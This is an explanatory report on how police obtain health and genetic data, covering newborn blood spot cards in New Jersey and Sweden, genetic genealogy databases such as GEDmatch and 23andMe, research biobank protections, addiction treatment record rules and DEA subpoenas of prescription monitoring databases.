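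State law did little to prevent the disclosure. It made screening information confidential "except as provided by law", which left room for a subpoena. A separate genetic privacy statute requires consent before anyone obtains a person's genetic information, but exempts both newborn screening and police efforts to identify someone in a criminal investigation. HIPAA would not have prevented the disclosure either, because it has an exception for grand jury subpoenas.

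The father's public defenders learned of the subpoena in early 2022 and asked the health department for every subpoena that police had served on the laboratory since 2017, with identifying details removed. The department refused, saying that grand jury records are secret. In July the public defender's office sued for the records together with the New Jersey Monitor, a news site that had also requested them. A judge ordered their release in January 2023. According to News From The States, the records showed that four police departments had used blood spots in five cases. That is about one case a year, but the public learned of them only because a defence lawyer noticed where the evidence came from.

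### The 2024 limits on retention and police access

On 20 June 2024, while a group of parents was suing over New Jersey's storage of the cards, the state's health department cut the retention period from 23 years to two. If a child tests positive for a disorder, the department removes the identifying details from one of the five spots and keeps that spot for up to 10 years. Parents can ask the department to destroy a card sooner or keep it for up to 10 years.

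On the same day, the attorney general restricted police requests. *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive No. 2024-03* (Platkin, 2024) requires officers to get approval from the director of the state's Division of Criminal Justice. Their written application must explain why the case is exceptional and why less intrusive methods would not work. They also need a search warrant or a subpoena from a court. A grand jury subpoena is no longer enough, but an administrative subpoena is sufficient in cases involving missing people or unidentified bodies.

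The directive might not have prevented the 2021 request, since an official could have accepted an unsolved rape case as exceptional and a court could have issued the subpoena. The new retention period would have prevented it, because the laboratory would have destroyed the boy's named card in 2014.

Neither change was made by statute. An attorney general can repeal the directive at any time, and it gives no one outside the government, including defendants, a right to enforce it. The two-year period is health department policy, and a later commissioner could lengthen it. State legislators also considered a bill, A4642, to restrict use of the cards, but Forensic's *NJ Bill Limits Use of Newborn Dried Bloodspot Cards* reports that they amended it to let police use the cards with a warrant.

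The department began destroying old cards in November 2024, and by May 2025 it had destroyed 1,014 of the 1,600 boxes of cards that were more than two years old. A future government could keep new cards for longer, but it could not recover the ones already destroyed.

### Parents' lawsuits in Texas, Michigan and New Jersey

Parents in several states have challenged the storage of blood spot cards without their consent. Settlements have led to the large-scale destruction of cards, but federal courts have recently rejected the parents' constitutional arguments.

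Texas parents sued in 2009, and a federal judge let the case proceed, reasoning that storing the blood was itself a continuing injury. The state settled by agreeing to destroy the roughly 5.3 million samples it had received before 27 May that year, although some scientists objected, The Independent reports. It later emerged that Texas had given hundreds of newborn samples to a US military laboratory that was building a forensic DNA database. A second group of parents sued over the sharing and lost in 2011. The judge found that they did not know whether their own children's blood had gone to anyone else and had never asked the state. Texas must now destroy cards after two years, according to the Institute for Justice (2023), a law firm that represents parents in such cases.

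In Michigan, the parents of nine children sued in 2018 in *Kanuszewski v. Michigan Department of Health and Human Services*. In 2022 Judge Thomas Ludington ruled that parts of the programme were unconstitutional, and the state agreed to destroy three million blood spots. In July 2023 he ordered the state to offer to return or destroy the nine children's blood, and to destroy it if their parents did not consent to storage within a year. Michigan Public (2023) quotes him as calling the state's justifications "sanctimonious rationales".

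A federal appeals court overturned his decision on 25 June 2025. The parents had relied on their constitutional right to direct their children's medical care, but the court held that storing blood is not medical care, and neither is using it for research, for quality checks or to identify crime or accident victims. The children had claimed that the state unlawfully seized their blood, and the court held that state law determines whether they have a property interest in it.

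This ruling shaped the New Jersey parents' case, which the Institute for Justice filed in November 2023. Castner, the federal judge, ruled in *Lovaglio v. Baston* in August 2025 that the parents could sue over the storage of their children's blood. She found that the two-year policy had not ended the dispute, because the state still kept every card without asking and had not shown that it would not return to the old retention period. But she followed the Michigan ruling in holding that storage did not infringe the parents' rights. On the unlawful seizure claim, she found no law giving the children a property interest in the spots and noted that the state's genetic privacy statute exempted newborn screening. She allowed the parents to amend their complaint.

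They did so, and Castner dismissed the new version on 30 October 2026. The parents intend to appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Court Dismisses New Jersey Parents' Lawsuit Challenging Retention of Baby Blood* (2026).

Castner did not decide whether police may use the cards. The parents had based their case on storage rather than police access, and her October opinion held that they lacked standing to challenge possible future sharing, according to The Dispute Index's *New Jersey defends blood-sample retention; parents demand consent* (2026). A state official had testified that the laboratory used these children's samples only for screening. This makes police use hard to challenge in advance. Parents can sue over it only if they know police took their child's card, and the state does not have to tell them.

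### Sweden and the murder of Anna Lindh

Sweden keeps blood spot cards from nearly everyone born there since 1975 in one collection, the PKU biobank at Karolinska University Hospital. The cards have no general retention limit, so the collection covers a larger share of the population every year.

On 10 September 2003 a man stabbed Anna Lindh in a Stockholm department store, and she died the next morning. Police came to suspect Mijailo Mijailović, who was born in Sweden in 1978. They obtained his newborn sample from the biobank to test their suspicion without having to approach him first, and its DNA matched traces from the crime. They did not search the whole biobank for a match. Mijailović confessed in January 2004 and received a life sentence.

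Sweden's biobank law had come into force only that January. It limited the use of the PKU samples to purposes such as diagnosis, quality control and research, which did not include criminal investigation. But the Code of Judicial Procedure lets investigators seize objects that may be important to a criminal investigation. The biobank law did not expressly exempt the cards, and the hospital handed over the sample.

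Which law should have prevailed depends on whether parliament meant the list of purposes to be complete. If it did, the police should not have been able to seize a card. If the list only governed what the hospital could do on its own initiative, the police could still seize a card, as they could any other evidence. Germany's dispute over the Luca guest list was similar, but Germany had a clearer rule, under which special laws on data use come first.

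Parliament handled the next request more openly. It temporarily amended the biobank law after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 500 Swedes, so that the samples could help identify the dead. The amendment did not resolve the conflict over seizure in criminal cases, which was left to the courts.

### Why retention matters more for samples than for records

Police can learn more from a stored blood card as laboratory methods improve, whereas a check-in record only ever contains what the app recorded, usually a name, a place and a time. The hospital took Mijailović's blood six years before the British geneticist Alec Jeffreys developed DNA profiling in 1984. The New Jersey laboratory received the boy's card in 2012, about six years before American police began to solve cases regularly with genetic genealogy. Nobody could have told either family what police would later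 be able to learn from the blood, so even a careful consent form would have been out of date by the time police used the card.

Stored cards may also let doctors diagnose a disorder years later, or test a new screening method on samples from children known to have had the disease. New Jersey tries to keep some of this benefit by storing one spot without a name when a child tests positive. Police can't ask for a particular child's spot if the laboratory no longer knows which one it is, but the DNA could still identify the child or a relative if someone compared it with another sample.

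A card also exposes people who never gave a sample. A child inherits half of their DNA from each parent, so police can use a son's card to link his father to a crime. The New Jersey suspect was old enough in 1996 that his own newborn card, if he had one, would have passed the 23-year limit long before 2021, but his son's card had not. Asking the state to destroy a parent's card therefore offers limited protection while the state still holds their children's cards.

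Lawyers for the New Jersey parents say the state has more than 100,000 births a year. At that rate, the state would store about 2.3 million cards under a 23-year retention period and about 200,000 under a two-year period. Under the new policy, police can no longer use the card of a suspect's nine-year-old child, but they could still request a one-year-old's card.

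## Genealogy and research DNA databases

New Jersey police could sequence a boy's newborn blood spot to investigate his father because the state already had the sample. In most genetic genealogy cases, police search databases that people have joined to trace their ancestry or find relatives. Medical researchers hold other large DNA collections. Depending on the collection, a company's terms of service, a setting that each user chooses, an institution's policy or a statute may keep police out. Investigators have got around terms of service and user settings.

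### How genetic genealogy finds a suspect

Police databases such as the FBI's Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) hold short profiles, mostly from people who have been arrested or convicted. According to *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*, a profile covers 16 to 27 short tandem repeats, places where a piece of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. This is enough to show who left a bloodstain. A profile can also reveal a parent, child or full sibling, but *A machine learning approach for missing persons cases with high genotyping errors* explains that it cannot reliably identify more distant relatives.

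Genetic genealogy uses about 600,000 to a million single-letter differences in DNA, known as SNPs. These reveal distant kinship, ancestry and the risk of some diseases. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* describes the usual steps in order.

1. A laboratory extracts DNA from the evidence and makes a short profile, which police compare with those in their own database.
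2. If nothing matches, the laboratory produces a SNP profile, and a genealogist uploads it to a genealogy database that accepts outside profiles.
3. The database lists users who share long segments of DNA with the unknown person. Genealogists measure segments in centimorgans (cM). A segment one centimorgan long has about a 1% chance of breaking up when a parent passes it on, so long shared segments point to a recent common ancestor.
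4. From the total shared, the genealogist estimates how the two people are related. The genealogist then builds family trees and looks for someone of the right age and sex who lived in the right place.
5. Police obtain that person's DNA, often from something they have thrown away, and compare its short profile with the one from the crime scene.

The fourth step can take a lot of work when the match is a third cousin. Third cousins share one pair of great-great-grandparents. The line from one cousin up to either ancestor and down to the other cousin passes through eight births, each of which halves the expected share of DNA. With two ancestors, the expected share is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. A parent and child share half their DNA, or about 3,400 cM, so third cousins share 1/64 as much, or about 53 cM.

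The reverse calculation, from shared DNA to relationship, is less certain. According to *Recreational Genetic Databases, Artificial Intelligence, and Forensic Genetics*, estimates of kinship become much more ambiguous below about 200 cM. Third cousins and second cousins twice removed, for example, both share 53 cM on average. Even if the genealogist correctly guesses "third cousin", the match has eight pairs of great-great-grandparents, and the suspect could descend from any of them. If every couple in those families had three children, the match would have 54 third cousins through each pair, or 432 in all, none of whom need to have taken a DNA test.

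A second match can greatly shorten the list. If it is a third cousin from an unrelated family, the suspect must descend from both families, so the genealogist looks for a marriage between them. If there is only one, and the couple had three children, the suspect is probably one of them, and police may need to test only one or two people. Adoptions and unrecorded fathers can make the family trees wrong. The genealogist Deborah Kennett also warns in Science News' *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients' data from police* that matches with fifth cousins and beyond may be false.

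### GEDmatch and the Golden State Killer

GEDmatch, a website run by two genealogy hobbyists, let people who had tested with different companies compare results. It became famous in April 2018, when California police arrested Joseph DeAngelo as the Golden State Killer, who had committed murders and rapes across the state in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had searched genealogy databases with DNA from a 1980 double murder, found distant relatives and traced a family tree to DeAngelo. DNA on a discarded tissue confirmed the result. DeAngelo pleaded guilty to 13 murders in 2020.

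Early reports credited GEDmatch with the breakthrough in the Golden State Killer case, but The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* (2023), citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes it to MyHeritage. The genealogist Barbara Rae-Venter uploaded the suspect's DNA profile there without telling the company, after an FBI lawyer concluded that police could go wherever the public could.

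GEDmatch told its users that police could search the site to solve murders and sexual assaults. In 2019 its co-founder Curtis Rogers let police in Utah search for the attacker of an elderly woman, although the crime was neither. Rogers did not tell users, and later called the case "as close to a homicide as you can get". The search led to a teenager, whose DNA on a milk container and juice box matched blood from the scene.

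After an outcry, GEDmatch added robbery and aggravated assault to the crimes for which police could search its database, but on 18 May 2019 it excluded all users from police searches unless they opted in. This immediately removed about 1.25 million DNA profiles from those searches. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Consumer genetic testing firms may not be able to block police access* (2019), Rogers says the aim was to strengthen genetic genealogy by easing privacy concerns.

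In July 2019, less than two months after the new default took effect, a Florida judge overrode it by granting an Orlando detective a warrant to search the whole database, including users who had not opted in. GEDmatch complied within a day, and the New York Times revealed the warrant that November. Erin Murphy, a law professor quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2019), called it "a signal that no genetic information can be safe", which is slightly overstated because companies can contest such warrants. Ancestry, which runs the largest consumer DNA database, reported that it had challenged one in 2019 on jurisdictional grounds and handed over nothing.

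In December 2019 GEDmatch's founders sold it to Verogen, a forensic DNA company that Truthout described as having ties to the FBI. Qiagen, a larger biotechnology company, bought Verogen about three years later. A business that supplied crime laboratories now held the DNA data that users had uploaded to a hobbyists' site.

### Searches that reached people who had opted out

In July 2020 hackers broke into GEDmatch and switched all 1.45 million profiles to allow police searches, although only about 280,000 users had opted in. Techdirt's *DNA Company Accidentally Exposes Opted Out Users' Data To Law Enforcement* (2020) reported that the company refused to say whether police had searched during that time.

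Genealogists had also found a way around the opt-out setting. If they entered search terms in a particular way, one of GEDmatch's comparison tools would show users who had opted out. The Intercept saw a demonstration and reviewed messages in which three prominent genealogists discussed the method. One of them, Margaret Press, co-founded the DNA Doe Project, whose volunteers identify unknown bodies. In 2020, Press described using an opted-out profile to make an identification and keeping this quiet. Another genealogist, Cairenn Binder, said in a mock cross-examination at a 2023 conference that she had used the loophole "maybe up to a dozen" times.

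Press later acknowledged that the project had used such profiles between May 2019 and January 2021, and said she regretted discouraging colleagues from reporting the loophole. A representative of CeCe Moore, another of the three, told Biometric Update that the article contained inaccuracies and misrepresentations. The strongest evidence is therefore Press's admission and the demonstration, which indicated that the loophole was still open in August 2023. Nobody has established how often genealogists used it to look for suspects rather than to identify the dead. GEDmatch made all its users searchable in cases of unidentified remains in January 2021, so those searches no longer needed the loophole.

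Defendants have trouble finding out which databases investigators searched. Prosecutors commonly treat a genealogy match as a tip, like one from an informant, and argue that they need not disclose it. Police arrested Bryan Kohberger for the 2022 murders of four Idaho students, but the affidavit supporting his arrest left out the genealogy work. Prosecutors then resisted naming the databases, partly to protect hundreds of innocent relatives in the family tree. The trial judge later refused to exclude the evidence, finding that Kohberger had no reasonable expectation of privacy in DNA left at the scene. Kohberger pleaded guilty in July 2025, so an appeals court is unlikely to review that reasoning.

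### The case for police access

Genetic genealogy has solved murders and rapes that other methods could not. Investigators have used it to close hundreds of cold cases, and Moore says she helped with more than 200. *'A miracle': Teen murdered nearly 26 years ago identified through genetic genealogy* (Dhandapani and Boyette, 2026) reports that a girl known only as "Chelsea Jane Doe" was identified in summer 2026 as Tiffany Bradley. In August 2026, Forensic's *Genealogy Leads to Suspect in 2004 Murder* reported a murder charge in the stabbing of a woman in Cleveland, which had gone unsolved for more than two decades.

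The technique can also clear innocent people. Christopher Tapp spent 20 years in prison for an Idaho murder, and a court exonerated him in 2019 after genealogists led police to the man whose DNA was at the scene. Moore argues that police should use genealogy earlier in investigations to spare people who would otherwise come under suspicion. Supporters can also point out that a search affects most users very little. The genealogist sees a name or alias, a contact address and the amount of shared DNA, and ignores nearly everyone in the database.

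This is a strong argument for allowing some searches, much stronger than any that ministers in Singapore could offer for TraceTogether, which had produced nothing useful. It is a weaker argument for overriding people's choices, because many of the successes came from databases open to police. The Intercept cites an estimate that about 700,000 GEDmatch users had opted in to police searches by 2023. FamilyTreeDNA, another genealogy company, also allows police searches and includes its American customers by default. Nobody has published a count of the cases that only opted-out profiles could have solved, or of the searches that led police to the wrong family.

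Consent is a problem even in the open databases because, as with the New Jersey boy's card, the DNA usually leads police to a relative of the person it came from. Natalie Ram, a law professor at the University of Maryland, notes that even people who cut off their families cannot stop a relative's DNA from revealing theirs. In 2018 researchers led by MyHeritage's former chief scientist predicted that a database of about three million people could be used to identify nearly every American of European descent, including those who had not chosen to join it.

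### 23andMe's promises and its bankruptcy

23andMe, which sells ancestry and health tests, has kept police out more successfully than GEDmatch. It accepts only its own tests, so an investigator cannot simply upload a profile from a crime scene. It also refuses requests it considers legally invalid. Its first transparency report, in 2015, listed four police requests concerning five users. The company had resisted all four, according to Kwong, writing for a Harvard health law centre. 23andMe says it has never released customer information to law enforcement.

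23andMe's record is impressive, but the company promises only to resist disclosure until the law compels it. Its *Guide for Law Enforcement* includes a rule particularly well suited to genetic data. Even if a customer authorises the release of their own data to police, 23andMe will withhold the identities of that customer's genetic relatives unless those relatives agree in writing.

In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy and put its database of about 15 million customers up for sale. HIPAA did not cover the database. At a Senate hearing, a senator warned that customers' only protection was the company's own privacy policy, which a buyer could change "on a whim" (U.S. Senate, 2026). More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without customers' consent. Its interim chief executive told Congress that by June about 1.9 million customers, roughly 15%, had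 asked it to delete their data. They may have feared hackers or advertisers more than police.

TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, completed its $305 million purchase of 23andMe in July 2025, after outbidding the drug company Regeneron. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, to let customers delete their data, and to transfer genetic data in any later sale only to an American buyer that adopted the same policy. 23andMe still publishes its *Transparency Report* (2015), which it last updated in April 2026. The privacy promises survived the sale only because TTAM chose to offer them and the court approved the sale on those terms.

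Those promises had not protected customers from hackers. A breach announced in October 2023 exposed data on 6.9 million people, and criminals offered some of it for sale. In July 2026 the Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026) announced an $18 million settlement with a group of states, in addition to a $46.75 million class action settlement.

### UK Biobank and research samples

UK Biobank holds blood, saliva, urine and health records from 500,000 people who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. It told them in its *Information Leaflet* (2010) that it would not give police, security services or lawyers access "unless forced to do so by the courts". Its governance framework said it would resist such access "vigorously in all circumstances". UK Biobank keeps names apart from samples and results, and only a few staff can use the code that links them, according to its *Further Information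 Leaflet* (2009). A detective with a name would therefore need those staff to find the sample, and they could do so if a court ordered it.

No court appears to have tested this policy. *Forensic uses of research biobanks* (Dranseika, Piasecki and Waligora, 2015) describes a Scottish case that shows how a test might go. Police used a warrant to obtain a blood sample that Stephen Kelly had given to researchers, and the evidence from it helped to convict him of recklessly infecting a sexual partner with HIV. UK Biobank could argue that losing volunteers would damage research for everyone, but a judge might still order disclosure in a murder case.

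Outside oversight of the policy has weakened. An independent council monitored UK Biobank until 2018, when a committee of UK Biobank's own board replaced it on the council's recommendation, according to UK Biobank's *Ethics*. The promise about police also covers only data that UK Biobank holds. A June 2026 oversight report from UK Biobank (2026) described three cases in which people exported participants' data, without names, from its research platform and offered it for sale on the Chinese resale site Xianyu.

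Dranseika and colleagues argue that researchers face a dilemma. Volunteers may refuse to give samples if they learn that police might use them, but they cannot weigh that risk if researchers don't tell them. The evidence on how many would refuse is mixed. In an American survey of 5,000 people, 84% wanted a law to protect research data from law enforcement. In Sweden, 88% accepted police access to samples that health services had stored, and only 6% said it would reduce their trust. Yet about 2,000 Swedes asked for their newborn samples to be destroyed after the press covered the police's use of the collection in 2003, which is the clearest sign of a chilling effect in any of these cases.

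Dranseika and colleagues propose banning police access that discourages volunteers and, where a ban is impossible, telling volunteers about the risk. Estonia has such a ban for its national gene bank, but the law does not cover other Estonian collections.

### Certificates of Confidentiality

Under US federal law, a Certificate of Confidentiality forbids researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive data about participants in legal proceedings without the participants' consent. Congress created the certificates in 1970 because drug users would not talk to researchers who might have to name them in court. *Certificates of confidentiality* (Wolf, Ram and colleagues, 2024) describes how Congress strengthened the protection in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Federally funded studies now receive a certificate automatically, and others can apply. The data are "immune from legal process",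 courts may not admit them as evidence without consent, and the protection covers every copy permanently.

The best-known test of the certificate came in New York in the 1970s, when police investigating a murder wanted photographs of a methadone clinic's patients. The clinic's director, Dr Newman, refused to provide them, and a judge held him in contempt. But the state's highest court ruled in *People v. Newman* that the certificate gave the photographs statutory protection. In Kelly's case, by contrast, a warrant had overridden the confidentiality of research.

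In *North Carolina v. Bradley*, the researchers won, but only after a participant had lost confidentiality. A defendant wanted the research records of this participant, a prosecution witness, in order to challenge the witness's testimony. The trial and appeal courts both refused because they found the records irrelevant, and neither ruled on the certificate. Before the appeal was decided, however, the trial judge had let lawyers on both sides see the records so that they could argue it.

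There are few other rulings, partly because universities' lawyers avoid seeking them. They fear that a defeat would weaken certificates everywhere, so they often offer redacted data or rely on other legal arguments. In a survey of ethics board chairs, reported in *Institutional Review Boards' Use and Understanding of Certificates of Confidentiality*, 45% agreed that certificates gave nearly absolute protection and 31% disagreed. One chair summed up lawyers' attitude as "if there's a Certificate, find another way to get information". This suggests that certificates work mostly by discouraging requests.

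Wolf and colleagues argue that a certificate's protection would survive a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has upheld a similar shield for road safety data. They expect rare exceptions for defendants who can show an exceptional need, and think a judge should review the records privately first in those cases. Such exceptions would not give police access. The bigger gap is that a certificate protects only information created or compiled for research, so it does not cover DNA that someone uploads to GEDmatch to find a cousin.

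### What each kind of protection rests on

| Protection | Example | Who can change it | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's terms | 23andMe, MyHeritage | The company or its next owner | 23andMe says it has released nothing; investigators searched MyHeritage without its knowledge |
| A user's setting | GEDmatch | The user, but also the company that runs the software | A judge overrode it, hackers reset it and genealogists bypassed it |
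| An institution's policy | UK Biobank | The institution's board | No known test, but a warrant reached Kelly's research sample |
| A statute | Certificates of Confidentiality | Congress | The photographs in *Newman* stayed closed; lawyers saw the records in *Bradley* |

A user's setting was the easiest of the four safeguards to defeat, even though the user controls it. It works only if the software applies it, the company keeps offering it and no judge orders the company to ignore it. 23andMe's terms protected users better, largely because the company refused outside uploads and was willing to fight requests. Of the four, only a statute is binding on a judge in a murder case.

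All four protect people who gave their DNA, but none keeps a suspect's third cousin out of a detective's family tree. Maryland addressed this in 2021 by regulating police searches. Officers need a judge's approval and must certify that the crime is a serious violent one and that other reasonable methods have failed. They may use only databases that have told users about police searches and obtained their consent, which rules out a warrant like Florida's. They also need consent from relatives whose DNA they want to test, so they cannot lie to a suspect's mother to get a sample, as police did in a Florida case.

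## American patient records: drug treatment, prescriptions, reproductive and gender care

American law still guards drug treatment records, like those of the methadone patients whose photographs Dr Newman kept from New York police, more closely than most others. Police need a special court order to use a clinic's record against someone who takes methadone there for an opioid addiction. But if the same person collects buprenorphine, another drug for the same addiction, from a pharmacy, the prescription usually goes into a state database, and the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can demand records from it without a judge's prior approval. Abortion records had extra federal protection for less than a year. Whether the records of young people receiving gender care have been disclosed has depended on the hospital and the judge.

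### 42 CFR Part 2

In 1972 Congress passed the Drug Abuse Office and Treatment Act, which made the records of drug treatment programmes confidential. The legislators who settled its final text wrote in their report, U.S. Congress' *Drug Abuse Office and Treatment Act of 1972* (1972), that without an assurance of privacy, fear of exposure "will discourage thousands from seeking the treatment they must have". They also stated that investigators could obtain the records only as the Act allowed. Congress gave the records of alcohol patients similar protection in the 1970s and merged the two laws in 1992.

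The detailed rules are in Part 2 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually called Part 2. They cover addiction treatment programmes that receive federal assistance, which can be as little as a federal registration to dispense methadone. They usually do not cover an emergency room that revives someone after an overdose, because treating addiction is not its main purpose.

Under the current statute, *§ 290dd–2* of the U.S. Code, no federal, state or local authority may use a patient's record against them without their consent or a court order. Prosecutors may not offer it as evidence, agencies may not consider it in their decisions, and police may not use it in an investigation or cite it to get a warrant. The protection continues after the patient leaves treatment. The statute does not stop staff from reporting suspected child abuse under state law.

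eCFR's *Court Orders Authorizing Use and Disclosure* (2026) sets out what a judge must find before letting police use a record to investigate or prosecute a patient:

- the crime is extremely serious, such as murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery or child abuse
- the record is reasonably likely to contain information of substantial value
- other ways of getting the information are unavailable or would not work
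- the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient, to the patient's relationship with the doctor and to the programme's ability to treat others
- the programme has had the chance to be represented by a lawyer independent of the police.

A possession charge would not normally meet the first condition. Even if the judge grants the order, it only permits disclosure, and police also need a subpoena or similar demand to compel it. CoE-PHI's *Criminal Court Orders Authorizing Disclosure of SUD Treatment Record*, a guide for treatment providers, warns that an ordinary subpoena, warrant or court order does not on its own permit disclosure of Part 2 records. The programme must receive notice and a chance to oppose the disclosure order, but the rules do not require anyone to notify the patient.

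Investigators can get records more easily when they suspect the drug treatment programme itself, for instance of billing fraud. A judge may then order their release without telling the programme first, but investigators may not use what they find to prosecute patients.

### The revised rule of 2024

Part 2 made it awkward for doctors to share information, because patients had to consent to particular disclosures. In 2020 Congress made sharing easier but set stricter limits on using the records against patients. The older text had barred using records to investigate a patient or to bring or support criminal charges. The new text added civil, administrative and legislative proceedings, and explicitly mentioned warrant applications.

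HHS issued the matching regulations in February 2024 and required compliance by 16 February 2026. A patient can now consent once to all future sharing for treatment, payment and health care operations. Hospitals and insurers that receive records this way may pass them on under HIPAA's looser rules, but nobody may use them in proceedings against the patient without specific consent or a court order. HHS also replaced Part 2's criminal penalties with HIPAA's civil and criminal penalties. Three days before the deadline, HHS announced a civil enforcement programme, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Compliance Deadline for Part 2 Final Rule*.

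The revised federal rules on addiction treatment records, known as Part 2, make mistakes more likely because they do not require hospitals to keep these records apart from the rest of a patient's file. A clerk answering a subpoena may not notice that a few pages came from an addiction clinic. As a partial safeguard, investigators of a treatment programme who discover that they obtained such records without the required order must stop using them and, within 120 days, apply for an order, return the records or destroy them.

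### People v. Newman

A law other than Part 2 protected Robert Newman's patients, and Fuld (1973), in *People v. Newman*, explains why the difference mattered. Newman directed New York City's methadone programme. On 7 June 1972, someone shot Talmadge Berry dead in Manhattan. A witness who attended a methadone clinic told police she believed she had seen the killer in its waiting room. Prosecutors served Newman with a grand jury subpoena for photographs of the clinic's Black male patients aged 21 to 35.

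Newman refused, and a judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail for contempt. An appeals court upheld the decision but narrowed the search. The witness would look through the photographs under Newman's supervision, and police would see only the one she picked out. Newman still objected and took the case to the state's highest court.

Chief Judge Fuld rejected the claim of doctor-patient privilege because clinic staff had taken the photographs to make sure that each patient got the right dose, which he considered administration rather than medical care. But the Attorney General and the health secretary had both protected methadone programmes like Newman's under the 1970 law that created Certificates of Confidentiality, although the Attorney General's letter came five months after the murder. The prosecutor argued that the 1972 Act, which let a judge order disclosure for good cause, had superseded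 the 1970 law. Fuld held that both applied, because the 1972 Act covered drug programmes in general, including job training and education, while the 1970 law gave absolute protection to research that depended on it. The federal government had filed a brief supporting the clinic.

Judge Breitel dissented, arguing that Congress had deliberately left the decision to judges in 1972 and that the majority's reading might let a murderer go free.

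If the clinic had had only the 1972 Act to rely on, the narrow search ordered by the appeals court would probably have gone ahead. It would probably go ahead under Part 2 today as well, because murder is on its list of extremely serious crimes and the witness had no other obvious way to identify the man. Newman won because his programme also counted as research and he was willing to risk jail while the courts decided.

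### Prescription monitoring databases

Every state now has a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of prescriptions for drugs that can be abused. In New Hampshire, pharmacies must report the patient's name, address and date of birth, the drug and quantity, the date, the prescriber, the number of refills and how the patient paid. The monitored drugs include opioid painkillers, Xanax, the sleeping pill Ambien and testosterone. Many transgender men take testosterone, so the databases can be used to identify them.

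Doctors use state prescription databases to see whether a patient is already getting the same drug elsewhere. Police want access for much the same reason, and also to find doctors who sell prescriptions. A database can reveal such prescribing faster than visits to dozens of pharmacies. Drug enforcement was one of the databases' purposes from the start, so police access is not function creep in itself. Disputes have been over how much evidence police need before they can see a patient's record.

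In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an early prescription-tracking law. New York required doctors to send the state a copy of each prescription for the most dangerous legal drugs, and stored patients' names and addresses on a computer for five years. Patients and doctors argued that fear of exposure would discourage people from using drugs they needed. Karst, in a short account also titled *Whalen v. Roe*, notes that Justice Stevens's opinion distinguished two privacy interests, in keeping personal matters from disclosure and in making important decisions independently. Stevens accepted that the law might affect both, but found the threat too slight to make it unconstitutional.

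New York's system was small and closed by modern standards. Few officials could see the files, the law penalised unauthorised disclosure, and the state destroyed the records after five years. Stevens left open what the Constitution might require of a system without such protections. The decision therefore supports collecting prescription data, but gives little guidance on whether the DEA should be able to get the data with a subpoena.

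### Oregon and New Hampshire against the DEA

Oregon and New Hampshire required police to get a court order based on probable cause before seeing a patient's record. The DEA refused to follow these laws. The Controlled Substances Act allows it to issue an administrative subpoena for any records it considers relevant to a drug investigation, and to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena if the recipient does not comply.

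In September 2012 the DEA served two subpoenas on Oregon's programme, for the records of one patient and two prescribers. Oregon asked a federal court to declare that the agency needed a court order. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), four patients and a doctor joined the case and argued that the agency needed a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge agreed with them, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision in June 2017.

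McKeown (2017), in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration*, held that federal subpoena law overrode Oregon's requirement. She did not decide the Fourth Amendment question because the DEA had not asked for the records of the patients and doctor who raised it, so they lacked standing. The doctor had testified that an earlier DEA investigation made him more reluctant to prescribe, and the patients had testified that the prospect of DEA access could change how they sought treatment. McKeown did not call these fears unreasonable, but under Supreme Court precedent, fear of future surveillance was not enough for standing. The New Jersey parents' challenge to future sharing of blood spots failed for the same reason.

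Under New Hampshire's even firmer law, the database was not subject to subpoena. In June 2018 the DEA subpoenaed the programme's manager, Michelle Ricco Jonas, for more than two years of one person's records. The state's lawyers refused on her behalf and told the agency to get a court order. The ACLU and the state's medical society supported them. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, ruled for the DEA in January 2022.

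Howard (2022), in *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas*, reasoned that the subpoena bound the manager and not the state, because only she could be held in contempt for ignoring it. Even if the state were the real target, he added, Congress had meant the subpoena power to reach state records. He saw no sign that Congress wanted drug investigators to depend on the states' voluntary cooperation.

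Howard also rejected the Fourth Amendment argument, as the lower court had. The magistrate judge there had found that patients could not reasonably expect privacy in these records, partly because state law required pharmacies to report them and allowed some sharing. This reasoning is hard on patients, because the same New Hampshire statute that required the reports also promised a probable cause test, and the court counted the requirement against patients' privacy while setting aside the promise. But the state already let officers inspect doctors' and pharmacists' own drug records without a court order, which weakened its claim that the information was specially protected.

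New Hampshire deletes prescription records after three years. By the time the court ruled, all the records covered by the DEA's 2018 subpoena were past that limit, and only a duty to preserve evidence for the lawsuit could have kept them available. States can still shorten the retention period to protect patients from the DEA, but doctors would then lose the older records too.

A federal court in Utah also upheld the DEA's access, and the Justice Department went to court in Colorado to get records for investigations of two pharmacies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Prescription Warrantless Searches Get New Challenge*.

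### The NarxCare score

Most states' prescription databases run on software from one company, Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health. Its product NarxCare turns a patient's prescription history into scores that appear on the doctor's or pharmacist's screen. Separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants run from 000 to 999. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, and the other digits depend on factors such as how many prescribers and pharmacies the patient has used, the dose, and whether prescriptions overlap. Another score estimates overdose risk. The company tells doctors that the scores should aid their judgement, not replace it.

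The evidence for the scores is limited. In 2021, Cochran and colleagues compared the opioid score with a standard questionnaire on drug use among people filling opioid prescriptions at pharmacies and found fair agreement. This suggests that the score carries some information about risky use, but it does not establish that giving doctors the score prevents overdoses or that a high score is a good reason to refuse a particular patient.

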